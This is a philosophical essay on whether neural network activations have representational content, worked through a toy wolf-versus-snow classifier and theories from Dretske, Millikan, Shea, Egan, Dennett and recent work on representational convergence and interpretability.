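If training can set a standard for the snow unit without anyone writing a rule, then facts about the unit's causes, effects and history should be enough to work out what it represents. Naturalistic accounts are attempts to identify which of these facts matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* uses the example of the thought that blossoms are forming. A theory of content has to explain why that thought is about blossoms forming, rather than about pigs flying or about nothing.

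Each account assigns a content to a state based on facts about that state. The accounts use many of the same facts, but they give different results for the snow unit.

### Information and the disjunction problem

Smoke carries information about fire because fire causes it. The philosopher Fred Dretske built a theory of content on relations of this kind, and information theory offers a way to measure them. Let *u* be what the unit does (fire or stay silent) and *w* be whether the picture contains a wolf. The mutual information between the two is

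I(U; W) = Σ p(u, w) log₂ [ p(u, w) / ( p(u) p(w) ) ],

where the sum runs over the four combinations of *u* and *w*. The fraction compares how often a combination occurs with how often it would occur if the unit had nothing to do with wolves. In that case, every fraction would be 1, every logarithm would be 0, and the unit would carry no information about wolves.

The unit fires on half of the 100 pictures and half contain wolves, so each combination would have a frequency of 0.25 by chance. The unit actually fires at a wolf with frequency 0.45, which contributes 0.45 × log₂ 1.8, or about 0.382 bits. Staying silent at a dog contributes the same. The two mismatches have a frequency of 0.05 each and contribute about −0.116 bits each, so the total is about 0.53 bits. Snow has no mismatches, so its two matches contribute 0.5 × log₂ 2 = 0.5 bits each. The total is one bit, the most a two-state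 unit can carry.

This suggests that a state represents whatever it carries the most information about. Dretske's early definition was stricter, requiring the state to make the condition certain. But it also picks out snow rather than wolves, because firing guarantees snow and makes a wolf only 90 per cent likely.

However, the unit carries as much information about white ground, and about the pattern of pixels that makes it fire, as it does about snow. Any network that takes only images as input can respond to snow only through pixels, so its units can never carry more information about snow than about pixels. A method that assigns a unit whatever content it carries the most information about therefore never gives a reason to prefer snow over pixels.

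The disjunction problem also remains. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, give an example in the style of Jerry Fodor, the philosopher who named the problem. A brain state usually occurs when someone sees a dog, but in poor light a horse can trigger it too. The state correlates better with "dog, or horse in poor light" than with "dog", and if that is what it represents, its occurrence when someone sees a horse in poor light is not a mistake.

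The same thing happens to the snow unit if some pictures show white sand. Suppose a new set of 100 pictures has 45 with snow, five with white sand and 50 with neither, and the unit fires at both snow and sand. It carries about 0.76 bits about snow but a full bit about "snow or white sand". The recipe therefore counts the five errors as successes, and it will do the same with any error that has a regular cause.

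If only what triggers the state in good conditions counts, someone has to say which conditions are good. If researchers choose them, the standard comes from the researchers again. Dretske once suggested that a learning period fixes the content, and that later triggers of other kinds are errors. This suits networks quite well, because training usually has a definite end. But Fodor objected that a horse in poor light would also have triggered the state during the learning period, had one been present. Likewise, white sand would have triggered the snow unit during training if the data had included it, and it seems wrong for the unit's content to depend on that omission.

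### Functions, producers and consumers

A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise. Hearts exist today because earlier hearts pumped blood, so pumping is what a heart is *supposed* to do, and a heart that doesn't pump is defective even if it thumps. Ruth Millikan, who studied under Sellars, used functions of this kind to explain representation in a 1984 book, and Dretske also came to rely on them. In this approach, called teleosemantics, a state with the job of indicating something can fail at that job, so its function sets a standard of correctness that nobody had to write down. Godfrey-Smith (1998), in *Semantics, teleological (teleosemantics)*, considers the approach better than other naturalistic theories at explaining error, but controversial because it makes the content of present thoughts depend on history.

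The approach has two main versions, which differ over whether the function of a signal's producer or that of its consumers fixes the content. In *Teleosemantics* (2016), David Papineau gives the example of a monkey that calls, the producer, and the monkeys that respond, the consumers. On Millikan's view, which Papineau shares, the consumers' behaviour fixes the content. If they respond by climbing a tree, the call represents whatever circumstance makes climbing a tree the right thing to do. Karen Neander focused on the producer instead, and held that a perceptual state represents the feature of the environment that it has the function of responding to.

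In the wolf classifier, the consumer is the final step, which outputs "wolf" whenever the unit fires. That output succeeds when the picture contains a wolf, so on Millikan's version the unit represents a wolf and is wrong ten times. On Neander's version, the unit more plausibly represents snow, or perhaps white ground, and is never wrong about these pictures. The idea of a function explains how the unit could be wrong at all, but defenders of both readings can use it.

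### Structure, and success at a task

Structural accounts concern patterns of states instead of single states. In a structural correspondence, relations among internal states mirror relations among things in the world. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams, 2025) gives the example of place cells in a rat's brain, each of which is most active when the rat is in a particular spot. Cells for neighbouring spots tend to excite each other, so their connections mirror the layout of the rat's surroundings. In some models of route planning, the brain uses these connections to find the shortest way to a goal.

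Correspondences are easy to find. Suppose that scores along some direction in a language model rise from "Lisbon" to "Paris" to "Berlin" to "Warsaw". The scores put the cities in order from west to east, but also from the mildest January to the coldest. The snow unit has only two states, so it corresponds to anything that can be present or absent.

Williams therefore requires that the system exploit the correspondence. First, the system's processing must respond to the internal relation. Differences in hue among neurons might happen to match something outside the brain, but nothing in the brain responds to their hue. Second, the system's success must depend on the match. Distances in a frog's neural activity might happen to mirror distances among asteroids in another galaxy, but this wouldn't help explain how the frog catches flies.

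Shea combines most of these ingredients. He holds that a representation is an internal state that bears an exploitable relation to the world, either a correlation or a correspondence, and takes part in internal processing that helps the system perform a task. What counts as success at the task depends on what stabilised the behaviour in the past, which can be natural selection, the behaviour's contribution to the system's own survival, or learning from feedback. Shea holds that the account applies equally well to deep neural networks.

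On Shea's account, as Williams summarises it, a frog snaps at little black flying things, but the habit persisted because those things were usually flies, or food. So the frog fails if it catches something black that isn't food. By the same reasoning, the snow unit represents wolves, because firing at snow led to success only when there was a wolf in the snow.

This seems right about what the network is supposed to do, but a bit odd about a unit that ignores fur and ears. That may be because the example is so small. If the network had a second unit for pointed ears and its last step weighed the two together, "wolf" would describe neither unit well. We would explain the network's success by citing snow and ears as separate kinds of evidence. So on an account like Shea's, what a unit represents can depend on how the rest of the network uses it.

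### Does training select anything?

All of these functions need a history, and a network's history is its training. Suppose the last step of the wolf classifier turns the unit's activation *a* (1 if it fires, 0 if not) into a probability of "wolf",

p = σ(va + b),

where *v* and *b* are adjustable numbers and σ is again the function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Let *y* be 1 if the picture's label is "wolf" and 0 if it is "dog". After each picture, the usual training method, gradient descent, changes *v* in proportion to

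(y − p) a.

Pictures without snow don't change *v*, because *a* is 0. Of the 50 pictures with snow, 45 raise *v* and five lower it. The increases and decreases balance when *p* is 0.9, since 45 × 0.1 = 5 × 0.9. Snow affects the result only through *a*, and wolves only through *y*, so a full history of the connection has to include both snow and wolves.

It's not obvious that training is a form of selection. A network has no offspring, and gradient descent adjusts one set of weights instead of choosing among rival ones. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) still treats training as artificial selection, in which a configuration of weights gets its function from its role in reducing the loss, the measure of error used in training. Shea's account doesn't need the comparison with evolution, because learning from feedback is enough. That seems the safer position, since each change to *v* depends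 on what the unit did and whether the answer was good.

Even so, training doesn't give every part of a network a function. Weights start at random values, and a direction that never affected the network's answers may keep much of its random starting form. It might still correlate with something interesting, but on these accounts it would represent nothing.

*The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) raises a different objection, that teleosemantics assumes an organised use of states and so can't explain how such use arises. In an untrained network, the later layers have no settled use for the earlier layers' outputs, and training shapes both sets of layers at once. This limits what teleosemantics can explain, but it seems the theory can still assign contents once training has given the layers stable roles.

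Historical accounts also face a problem with duplicates. The philosopher Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and accidentally creating Swampman, an exact duplicate of a person. Similarly, a random number generator could produce the wolf classifier's weights, though this is extremely unlikely. The two networks would give the same answer to every picture, but on a historical account only the trained one would represent anything.

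Landau and Keren report that Shea accepts this result for a new Swampman but thinks it would acquire contents as it learned from its surroundings. The lucky network couldn't do this if its weights never changed, though it could perhaps acquire a function if people kept running it because its answers were good. An ordinary copy of the trained network's file is a different case, because its weights came from training. Many people will still find it hard to believe that the lucky network and an identical trained one differ in content, especially if they expect content to explain what a network does.

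### What language models learn from text

A model's training target determines what counts as success. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital to Kraków and that the news barely spreads. A language model still completes "the capital city of Poland is" with "Warsaw". That answer is wrong if the model's task is to name the capital, but right if its task is to predict the next word that people write.

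Pre-training teaches a model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large body of text, and rewards only that prediction. Williams concludes that a model with no other training has only that task, whereas reinforcement learning from human feedback can give it the task of answering correctly, because people rate its answers partly for truth. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, reach a similar conclusion by separating a model's immediate function of predicting tokens from further functions that it performs by predicting them. They suggest that pre-training alone may be enough in special cases. For example, Othello-GPT learned only from records of moves in the board game Othello, and the best way to predict moves may be to track the board. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) is more doubtful that training a model to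 fill in missing words can give it a function that involves the world.

Williams also points out that a model might represent the world as a means of predicting text. To write in the voice of someone bad at geography, it might start from the real capitals and then introduce mistakes. Williams proposes testing this by changing the model's activations to match either the real capitals or the words that most often occur together, such as "Australia" and "Sydney". If the first change improves its predictions more, then the match with the real capitals explains the model's success at prediction.

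The argument from human feedback faces the disjunction problem again, because raters reward answers that they *believe* are true. A rater who hadn't heard about Kraków would reward "Warsaw". A pebble won't feed the frog however much it looks like a fly, but raters do reward the model for a plausible falsehood. So "what raters accept" explains the training at least as well as "what is true".

Coelho Mollo and Millière also argue that the states of CLIP, a model that learns to match pictures with captions, are not about the world in the relevant sense. Their reason is that nothing in CLIP's training gives it a function that involves the world. This is surprising, because the training penalises CLIP for matching a picture of a wolf with a caption about a dog. Whether that match is wrong surely depends on the world at least as much as a rater's opinion of an answer does.

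### Three options for a theory

*Representational Explanation for Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, an abstract for the 2026 meeting of the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology (ESPP), describes three possibilities: existing theories of representation might apply to AI systems as they stand, they might apply with important changes, or AI systems might need substantially different theories.

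According to the abstract, the first option is unlikely because most current systems have no direct causal contact with the world, and it's unclear whether their training counts as selection, or even as the right kind of learning. The third option could be fruitful, but a new theory that also used causes and selection would be a modified version of the old ones. A theory that used neither might no longer justify the methods that interpretability researchers have borrowed from cognitive science.

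That leaves the second option, which covers most of the proposals above. Its main difficulty is that AI systems learn from texts and photographs that people made. To show that such a system represents the world, one has to show that training favoured its states because of how the world is, not because of how people describe it. Otherwise, according to the abstract, the system would represent only how certain groups of people represent things.

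Coelho Mollo and Millière have a partial answer. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can think about it because they have heard or read about it, so indirect contact is not a barrier in itself. A language model could be connected to uranium in the same way. However, people who hear about uranium usually mean to talk about whatever the experts are talking about, and it's not clear what in a model's activations would play the role of that intention.

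The worry may also shrink as models change. In a later blog post about their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière note that language models have become more multimodal and are more often part of systems that use tools. If training rewards a model for what its tools achieve, the reward depends on more than what people say.

### Looking outside the network

In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) favour externalism, the view that content depends partly on a system's relations to its environment and society. They believe that many researchers look for content in the wrong place, inside the system itself. They imagine a bank whose neural network, SmartCredit, rates a customer called Lucie as high risk. Nothing in its roughly 150,000 connections shows why its output is about credit risk. They compare searching for content inside a network, for instance with feature visualisation, to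 examining a dollar bill's molecules to find out why it is valuable.

Cappelen and Dever adapt the philosopher Saul Kripke's theory of names. On that theory, someone who knows almost nothing about Richard Feynman can still refer to him by name, because a chain of speakers leads back to people who named him. SmartCredit never named anything and has no intention to use a word as others do, so they look for a more abstract way to fix reference and find it in training. Programmers labelled old cases as high or low risk, and training rewarded SmartCredit for matching the labels, which anchored its output to the property of being high risk.

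Cappelen and Dever also face the disjunction problem when they look outside the network for what fixes content. Suppose the programmer mislabels three low-risk customers, A, B and C, as high risk. The training cases labelled "high risk" then have in common only that each is high risk or is one of A, B and C. Cappelen and Dever consider whether the content is the property the cases actually share or the one the programmer meant to mark.

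The formula for scoring answers matters too. If SmartCredit gives a high-risk customer a 0.001 chance of being high risk instead of 0.01, the penalty rises by less than 2 per cent under one common formula, the Brier score, and by 50 per cent under another, log loss. Networks trained with different formulas may therefore treat difficult cases differently, and the property that best fits their answers may differ too.

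Cappelen and Dever choose whichever of these candidates would give the people interpreting the system the most knowledge. This is a sensible way to choose a useful label, but it makes their account less naturalistic than it first appears. What SmartCredit represents could depend on what the bank plans to do with its answers, so interpreters help to fix the content.

Cappelen and Dever's main point about training still seems right. Imagine a second network with the same weights as the wolf classifier, whose builders trained it to find snow and read its answer as "snow". It would be right on all 100 pictures, whereas the wolf classifier is wrong on ten, even though the two networks are identical inside. But they apply their theory only to outputs and leave internal states for later. For a hidden unit, researchers still have to examine the network to find out whether and how it uses that unit,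 as Shea's account requires.

### Convergence between networks

Separately trained networks often develop similar internal geometry. In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, that models converge on a shared model of reality as they grow and improve. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) describes it as treating images, text and brain activity as projections of one underlying world. If the hypothesis were right, it would seem to answer the ESPP abstract's worry, because the world is a natural explanation for agreement between a model that has seen only pictures and one that has seen only text.

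One way to measure agreement between two networks is to give them the same items, list each item's ten nearest neighbours in each network's activation space, and count how many neighbours the two lists share. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) instead compares the whole pattern of similarities between items. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that large networks can get high CKA scores by chance. Scores rise with the number of units in a layer, even for unrelated data. Researchers also tend to report the best match among all pairs of layers, and deeper networks have more pairs, so they have more chances of a high score.

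To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the items in one network, so that a picture no longer lined up with its own text, and measured how much agreement remained. They tested 204 pairs of vision and language models on 1,024 images with matching text. Before the correction, CKA scores had a correlation of 0.86 with how capable the language model was. Afterwards the correlation was 0.45, and they found no systematic increase in the scores with model size. When they measured agreement by shared neighbours instead, the correlation stayed near 0.85 after the correction. They concluded that networks converge on which things are close to which, but not on the distances between them, and named this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis.

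Researchers still disagree about what this means. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that the global trend may have disappeared because of how the correction treats the best match among layers, so global convergence remains an open question. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that the two kinds of measure differ in what they compare as well as in scale. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but says there is no consensus on what networks converge to.

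*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) is more sceptical. It compared language models and found an average CKA score of 0.864 for untrained models and 0.612 for trained ones. The paper attributes the similarity that remains after training to shared architecture and data, not to a common model of reality. Untrained networks presumably score high because even random layers preserve much of the similarity between their inputs. A high raw score is therefore weak evidence that networks learned the same thing, but this doesn't explain why neighbour agreement between vision and language models grows with capability.

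Landau and Keren argue that convergence between networks, however strong, wouldn't show what the networks represent. The measures compare activations with other activations, so the scores would be the same whatever the activations were about. If ten more networks learned from the same 100 pictures of wolves and dogs, they might all develop a unit that responds to snow. Their agreement would make it unlikely that the unit was a fluke, but it wouldn't show whether the unit represents snow or wolves.

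Landau and Keren also suggest that the correction by Gröger and colleagues shows the disjunction problem in practice. It's better to keep the two apart, because shuffling removes agreement that arises by chance. Snow and wolves appear together in the pictures because people photographed wolves in winter, so this connection would survive any such correction. The same goes for vision and language models. People took the photographs and wrote the text, usually about things that interested them, so the models may agree because of the world, because of what people notice in it, or both.

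## Whether content explains behaviour or only describes it

Two networks with the same weights respond to every picture in the same way, even if one learned to spot wolves and the other learned to spot snow. If their units differ in content, as theories based on training history imply, it is hard to see how that difference affects their behaviour. Fred Dretske illustrated this worry with a soprano whose high note shatters a glass. The word she sings has a meaning, but the glass breaks because of the sound's pitch and loudness, and it would have broken even if the word had meant something else or nothing.

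### The argument that content is idle

Applied to a neural network, the argument runs as follows:

1. A network's weights and its input fix all its activations and its output.
2. What an activation represents depends partly on something else, such as the network's training history, its environment or the norms of a community.
3. So two networks with the same weights can differ in content and still give the same output for every input.
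4. If a property can differ without any difference in the output, it adds nothing to a causal explanation of the output.
5. So content adds nothing to a causal explanation of the output.

Hardly anyone disputes premise 1. Some programs choose words partly at random, but the random numbers can count as part of the input. Someone could reject premise 2 by holding that content depends only on what is inside the network, but then it's unclear what connects a unit with wolves or snow, which are outside it. Zahnoun and Brandom can accept the whole argument, since neither considers content a cause. Naturalists mostly reject premise 4, or accept the conclusion but say that content explains something other than the output.

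The argument supports only the claim that representations are no part of our best explanations. It doesn't show that there are no representations, since a state could have content that never affected the output. Facchin distinguishes these two claims in *Defusing the representation-hungry challenge*.

### Egan's gloss

The philosopher Frances Egan accepts that content plays no causal role, but she doesn't want scientists to stop talking about it. In her Brains Blog precis of her 2025 book, *Deflating Mental Representation*, she says that a theory in computational neuroscience has two main explanatory parts. One is the mathematical function that a mechanism computes, together with the algorithm and the structures that carry it out. The other, which she calls the ecological component, consists of general facts about the organism's normal environment, including what its internal states reliably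 correlate with.

Her main example is David Marr's theory of how the visual system finds edges. In a much simplified version, the system computes a function that takes a row of brightness values and, at each point, adds the two neighbouring values and subtracts twice the value at the point itself. For the row 2, 2, 2, 8, 8, 8, the results at the four inner points are 0, 6, −6 and 0. The switch from positive to negative marks the place where the brightness jumps. The ecological component is the fact that in ordinary scenes brightness tends to jump at the edges of objects. Together, the function and the ecological component explain how the organism finds edges, and both can be stated without the word "represents".

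Egan calls the further claim that a state represents an edge a gloss, meaning an informal characterisation that serves a purpose. The gloss lets scientists classify the mechanism's runs as accurate or mistaken, and it connects the theory to the question they started with, such as how an animal knows where things are. Different purposes call for different glosses. The state that makes a frog snap correlates with flies, food and small dark moving things. Scientists may say it represents flies if they are studying the frog's place in its environment, food if they want to explain its survival, and small dark things if they want to know how the mechanism works.

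This fits the wolf classifier well. The weights make the unit fire in response to snow, and snow usually appears with wolves in these pictures. These two facts explain why the network is usually right. "Wolf" and "snow" are then glosses that serve different purposes, so nobody has to choose between them.

A reader of Egan's summary objected that scientists already use content to describe what they want to explain, for example recognising a face. Egan replied that the explanation need not be about content too. That seems right, since people can ask why a charm brings good luck and get an answer about coincidence and memory.

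Mace and Roskies raise a better objection in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*. Egan thinks that vehicles are real and only their contents are a gloss, but neuroscientists can't find the vehicles without assigning contents. They look for a signal that correlates with something, such as the onset of a cue, provisionally treat the signal as representing it, and then revise both the signal and the content. They may replace a single cell with a population, or the rate of firing with its timing. Interpretability researchers are in much the same position. They can read every activation exactly, but a layer has endlessly many directions, and researchers usually pick one out by looking for a direction that corresponds to something like snow or wolves.

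This shows that content is useful for finding causes, but not that content is itself a cause, and Mace and Roskies allow that a finished theory might do without it. *What Is a Theory of Neural Representation For?* proposes that talk of representation privileges some relationships over others and so helps scientists model the brain's causal structure, which fits this evidence quite well. For example, place cells correlate with where a rat is about to go as well as with where it is, but neuroscientists say that the cells represent its current location. Talk of representation can help in this way whether or not the word "represent" names a real property.

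Realists want to know why the gloss works. In *Frances Egan's Deflating Mental Representation*, a review of Egan's book, Orlandi (2026) argues that uncertainty about exactly what a toad's neurons represent doesn't show that they represent nothing. Orlandi also points out that the same barometer can serve as an altimeter or a tyre gauge, depending on what it measures and in what context. But this example supports Egan as much as Orlandi, because the needle moves the same way whatever the instrument is used for.

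Others doubt that Egan's position is stable. Ramsey (2021), in *Defending Representation Realism*, argues that versions of deflationism either misdescribe scientific practice or turn into ordinary realism or eliminativism. *Deflating deflationism about mental representation* similarly argues that if content explains nothing, scientists lose their main reason for positing mental representations.

Chirimuuta gives a more modest reply, based on Sellars's two images, in *A “Left Sellarsian” Response to a “Right Sellarsian” Proposal*. She agrees with Egan that explanations in cognitive science should mention only causes. But if scientists exclude content from these explanations from the start, they haven't discovered that it is missing from the world. This protects ordinary talk of meaning from elimination, but it doesn't help a researcher who wants to use content to explain what a network does.

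### Pumps, firing pins and maps

William Ramsey's own view starts from the requirement that a state counts as a representation only if it does a job we can recognise as representing. *Metaphor and Truth* (Tonneau, 2011) reviews the book in which Ramsey sets this out and describes its main examples. Suppose a biologist explains a process by positing a pump, but the structure only absorbs a chemical. The biologist has described a sponge, and calling it a pump is false, not just unhelpful.

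Ramsey thinks that many so-called representations are sponges in this sense. His main target is the receptor, a state that responds reliably to something and leads to suitable behaviour. A gun's firing pin responds reliably to the trigger and causes the shot, and its designers put it there for that reason, but it doesn't represent the trigger. The snow unit is much like a firing pin. It sits between snow and the answer "wolf", and training kept it because that arrangement worked, so even a state with a function might represent nothing.

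Ramsey does accept states that work as stand-ins. Driftwood that happens to lie in the shape of a route to a lake represents nothing until someone uses it as a map. Similarly, a rat might use an inner map in place of the maze, and find its way because the map's structure matches the maze's. Ramsey would say that content adds something here, since the match helps explain how the rat solves its problem. Tonneau is not convinced, because people use maps *as* maps, and it's unclear who or what does that with a map inside a rat's brain.

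Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin object to an earlier step, from correlation to content. The number of rings in a tree trunk correlates with the tree's age, but the rings have no content that could be true or false. Degenaar and Myin, in *Representation-hunger reconsidered*, report that Hutto and Myin find severe problems in the prominent attempts to get from this kind of natural information to content. Unlike Egan, Hutto and Myin conclude that basic forms of cognition involve no content.

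The usual reply is that animals and people deal with things that aren't there, so something inside them must stand in for the missing thing. Degenaar and Myin answer with a person who has always walked around a sideboard in her hallway. When someone removes it, she still takes the same curve in the dark. If her habit didn't involve a representation of the sideboard before, removing the sideboard can't have created one. Similarly, when a language model completes a sentence about Warsaw, the city's absence from the computer isn't enough to show that the model represents it.

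Hutto and Myin's objection works well against theories based on correlation alone. It is weaker against theories like Shea's that also require a state to contribute to success at a task, because success and failure provide something for the state to be right or wrong about.

### Real patterns and coarser causes

Daniel Dennett is less demanding about what it takes to have content. People take what he calls the intentional stance when they predict a system's behaviour by assuming that it has beliefs and goals and acts sensibly on them. A chess player can't practically track a program's circuits, but can often predict its next move by assuming that it wants to protect its queen. Dennett thinks a system really has beliefs if this strategy predicts its behaviour reliably and well.

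Dennett's 1991 essay "Real Patterns" explains why this is not just a convenient fiction. A pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than a full list. For a picture of 900 black and white dots, a full list takes 900 bits, one for each dot. If the picture consists of regular stripes with nine dots out of place, a shorter description gives a short rule for the stripes and the positions of the nine exceptions, which take about ten bits each, or about 90 in total. The stripes are real even though they're imperfect and someone could list every dot without mentioning them.

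Dennett also imagines Martians who can predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers and vocal cords as he orders 500 shares. They would still miss something if they didn't see that he could have placed the same order with very different movements. Philosophers who define causes by what happens under interventions, such as James Woodward, can similarly argue that the best cause to cite is often a coarse one. In Stephen Yablo's example, a pigeon that pecks at anything red pecks at a scarlet card. The card's being scarlet did make the pigeon peck, but "because it was red" is the better explanation, since it correctly implies that the pigeon would also have pecked at a crimson card.

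The same is true of networks. Suppose a unit's activation is 3.72 and any value above 2 would have produced the answer "wolf". "The activation was above 2" explains the answer better than the exact number does, and "there was snow in the picture" may explain it better still, because it covers many different arrangements of pixels. This weakens the inference, sometimes drawn from the idle argument, that nothing else can explain the output because the weights and activations fix it.

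However, one of these coarse causes is a range of activations and the other is a fact about the picture, so neither is a content. Dennett's view therefore supports appealing to content only where doing so captures a pattern that other short descriptions miss.

Dennett's intentional stance applies to a whole system, whereas interpretability researchers make claims about its parts. The philosopher Rosa Cao has asked for an account that assigns contents to the parts of a mechanism that play the representing role, and that lets researchers start from a role in a model and look for whatever fills it. This is a sensible addition to Dennett's view, because a chess program may act as if it wants to protect its queen without having any one state that researchers could change to remove that goal.

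### Correctness as an explanation of success

Nicholas Shea's defence of content changes what content is supposed to explain. In his replies to reviewers of *Representation in Cognitive Science*, he answers Egan's objection that the facts that determine content can explain behaviour without appealing to content itself. Shea agrees that reliable correlations can sometimes explain how an organism keeps producing an outcome, but he argues that they don't explain why some of these outcomes count as successes and others don't.

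Shea also denies that scientists' interests determine which content a representation has. Suppose a rat learns a route to food from one spot in a maze, and a cell that fires at that spot also correlates with a small black dot on the floor there. Either correlation might help someone predict where the rat will go, but the route leads to food because of where the rat starts, not because of the dot. He thinks this causal difference is as objective as any other in biology.

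This is a fair reply to the idle argument. The twin networks give the same outputs, but only the one whose task is to detect wolves makes mistakes, so content can vary with success even where it can't vary with output. It's not clear, though, that content *explains* the difference in success, because the difference in the networks' tasks alone accounts for their scores.

In the wolf classifier, the unit's correctness also explains little about the network's success. If the unit represents wolves, the network is right exactly when the unit is right. But the last step only copies the unit, so saying that the network is right because the unit is right does little more than restate that the network is right.

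A system that uses one state for many purposes gives content more to do. Imagine a delivery robot with an internal state *s* that changes as it moves. When it gets an order to go to a destination *d*, it travels the distance and direction *d* − *f*(*s*), where *f* pairs each state with a place in the building. If the robot is really at *x*, it ends up at *x* + *d* − *f*(*s*), so it misses its destination by

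*x* − *f*(*s*).

The miss is zero exactly when *f*(*s*) = *x*, that is, when the state is correct about where the robot is. If the wheels slip and *f*(*s*) is two metres too far east, the robot will stop two metres west of every destination, so a single error in the state explains the failures on every trip.

Egan could reply that *f* is only a mapping, like the scale on a thermometer, and that nothing here requires a special relation of representing. That may be right, but the formula would give wrong predictions with a different pairing of states and places, unless that pairing also changed the coordinates. The realist and the deflationist now agree on nearly everything about the robot, but they still disagree about whether a mapping that the predictions depend on should be called content.

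### Face cells that compute the same function

Egan's critics have also looked for a case in neuroscience where the mathematics isn't enough. Heemskerk (2025), in *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience*, accepts Egan's two conditions for content to be part of a theory. The first is that scientists must use content to tell states apart, so that a change in content would change the system itself. The second is that something other than the scientists' convenience must determine the content.

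Heemskerk's case is a 2017 study by Chang and Tsao of face-responsive cells in macaque monkeys. Chang and Tsao described each face with 50 numbers, 25 for its shape and 25 for its appearance, such as skin texture. They found that each cell has a fixed list of 50 numbers, and that its response depends on the dot product of that list with the face's numbers. An activation vector's score along a direction is also a dot product. Some cells respond mainly to shape and others mainly to appearance.

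A face described by two shape numbers and two appearance numbers might be (3, 1, 2, 5). A shape cell that weights these numbers by (1, 2, 0, 0) gives 3 + 2 = 5, and an appearance cell that weights them by (0, 0, 1, 2) gives 2 + 10 = 12. Heemskerk says that both cells compute the same function, so only their content can distinguish them.

An obvious reply is that multiplying by (1, 2, 0, 0) and multiplying by (0, 0, 1, 2) are different functions. Heemskerk answers that these numbers come from how each cell responds to particular aspects of faces, not from any mathematical principle, and that without that information we learn little from them about how monkeys recognise anyone. This is true, but Egan's ecological component already includes facts about what cells respond to. Heemskerk therefore needs content to be more than correlation.

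Heemskerk would also limit content to distinctions that the system can both take in and read out. Experimenters can often extract more from a cell than the rest of the brain can. Suppose a neuron fires 50 times a second for green and 100 times a second for blue, but every cell that receives its signals treats rates above 50 as 50. An experimenter can tell the two colours apart from the neuron's firing but the rest of the brain can't, so Heemskerk wouldn't count the difference as part of the content.

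To show that such content matters, Heemskerk imagines replacing each face shape with a sound that the cells and their receivers can pick up. The monkey would either stop recognising faces or recognise them by a different strategy, so a change in content changes the system. But this thought experiment changes the signals that reach the monkey's brain, whereas the idle argument concerns twins whose contents differ but whose processing is identical.

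Heemskerk's view also avoids the argument, but by effectively rejecting the premise that content depends on history or on a community. If content depends instead on what a system can take in and read out, the wolf classifier and its twin have the same contents because they have the same capacities. The drawback is that most familiar labels are then glosses. Heemskerk accepts this for "face", since Chang and Tsao defined "shape" precisely but never gave "face" a technical definition, and the same presumably goes for "wolf". It's also less clear how a state could be wrong if it represents only what the system can distinguish.

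### Does generalisation show that networks represent the world?

Another way to defend content is to argue that nothing else could explain how well networks do. Hilary Putnam famously argued that it would be a miracle for scientific theories to predict so much if they were nowhere near true and the things they posit didn't exist. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) apply this argument to neural networks in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They argue that it would be miraculous for networks to predict data they have never seen accurately unless their internal states corresponded, at least approximately, to things in the training data and so in the world.

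Bayes's theorem shows what this argument needs. Let *M* be the claim that a network has states that match the relevant things in the world, and let *S* be the claim that it generalises. Then

P(M | S) = P(S | M) P(M) / [ P(S | M) P(M) + P(S | not M) P(not M) ].

Suppose a quarter of networks have matching states, and that 90 per cent of those networks generalise, compared with 30 per cent of the rest. Then 22.5 per cent of all networks generalise with matching states and another 22.5 per cent generalise without them, so a network that generalises has only an even chance of having matching states. If only 1 per cent of the rest generalise, the chance rises to about 97 per cent. Anyone who calls generalisation without matching states a miracle is assuming that the figure for the rest is closer to 1 per cent than to 30.

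Whether success without a match would be a miracle depends on what a state has to match. The wolf classifier would get about 90 per cent of new pictures right if they came from the same source, which counts as generalising by the usual standard, yet the state it uses matches snow. If "the relevant things" can be anything that helps with the data, success without a match would be close to a miracle, but the argument gives no reason to choose wolves over snow as the content. If the relevant things have to be wolves, the argument would settle the content, but the classifier shows that success without a match is no miracle.

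So the argument is weakest in moving from the training data to the world. Networks that generalise must pick up regularities in their data, but these may be regularities in how people took the photographs. The argument gets stronger as a network succeeds in more varied conditions, since a shortcut that works in one setting will probably fail in another.

In *Do ML models represent their targets?*, Sullivan questions the argument even for successful scientific models. Scientists learn from toy models that are highly idealised and not very similar to their targets, and Sullivan thinks machine-learning models in science work the same way. Hutto and Myin's objection also applies, since a state can correspond very closely to snow without having any content about it.

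Following Jacqueline Harding, Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that activations represent a property only if they carry information about it, the network uses that information, and the activations can misrepresent it. To test for misrepresentation, they insert activations from an input that has the property while the network processes one that doesn't, then check whether the network becomes more likely to treat the second input as having it. Inserting the snow unit's activation from a picture of a wolf on snow makes the classifier label a dog on grass as a wolf. The unit therefore passes the test for "wolf", although it responds only to snow.

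They also apply the no-miracles argument to researchers' explanations of a network. If an explanation predicts the activations at every layer, and the activations pass Harding's tests when researchers intervene on them, it would be very surprising if the explanation didn't describe roughly what the network does. Their example is a network that learned modular addition. This use of the argument is more convincing because researchers can check each step of the explanation, not just the final answers. However, it supports an account of the network's mechanism, and that account may be just as accurate without the word "represents".

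### A predictive test for content claims

A researcher can always explain a network's output by writing down the whole calculation, from the input through every activation to the answer. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that this amounts to a proof that the network gives that output, but they consider it a poor explanation because it is long and gives little insight. They think good explanations compress, so that a short description lets someone predict many cases.

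This suggests a test for whether content explains a particular network's behaviour. A claim about content is explanatory if it predicts the network's response to new inputs or interventions better than any description of equal or shorter length that doesn't mention content. The limit on length is needed because a full description of the network's calculations would always predict its behaviour at least as well. The cases must be new because a description can fit old ones just by listing them.

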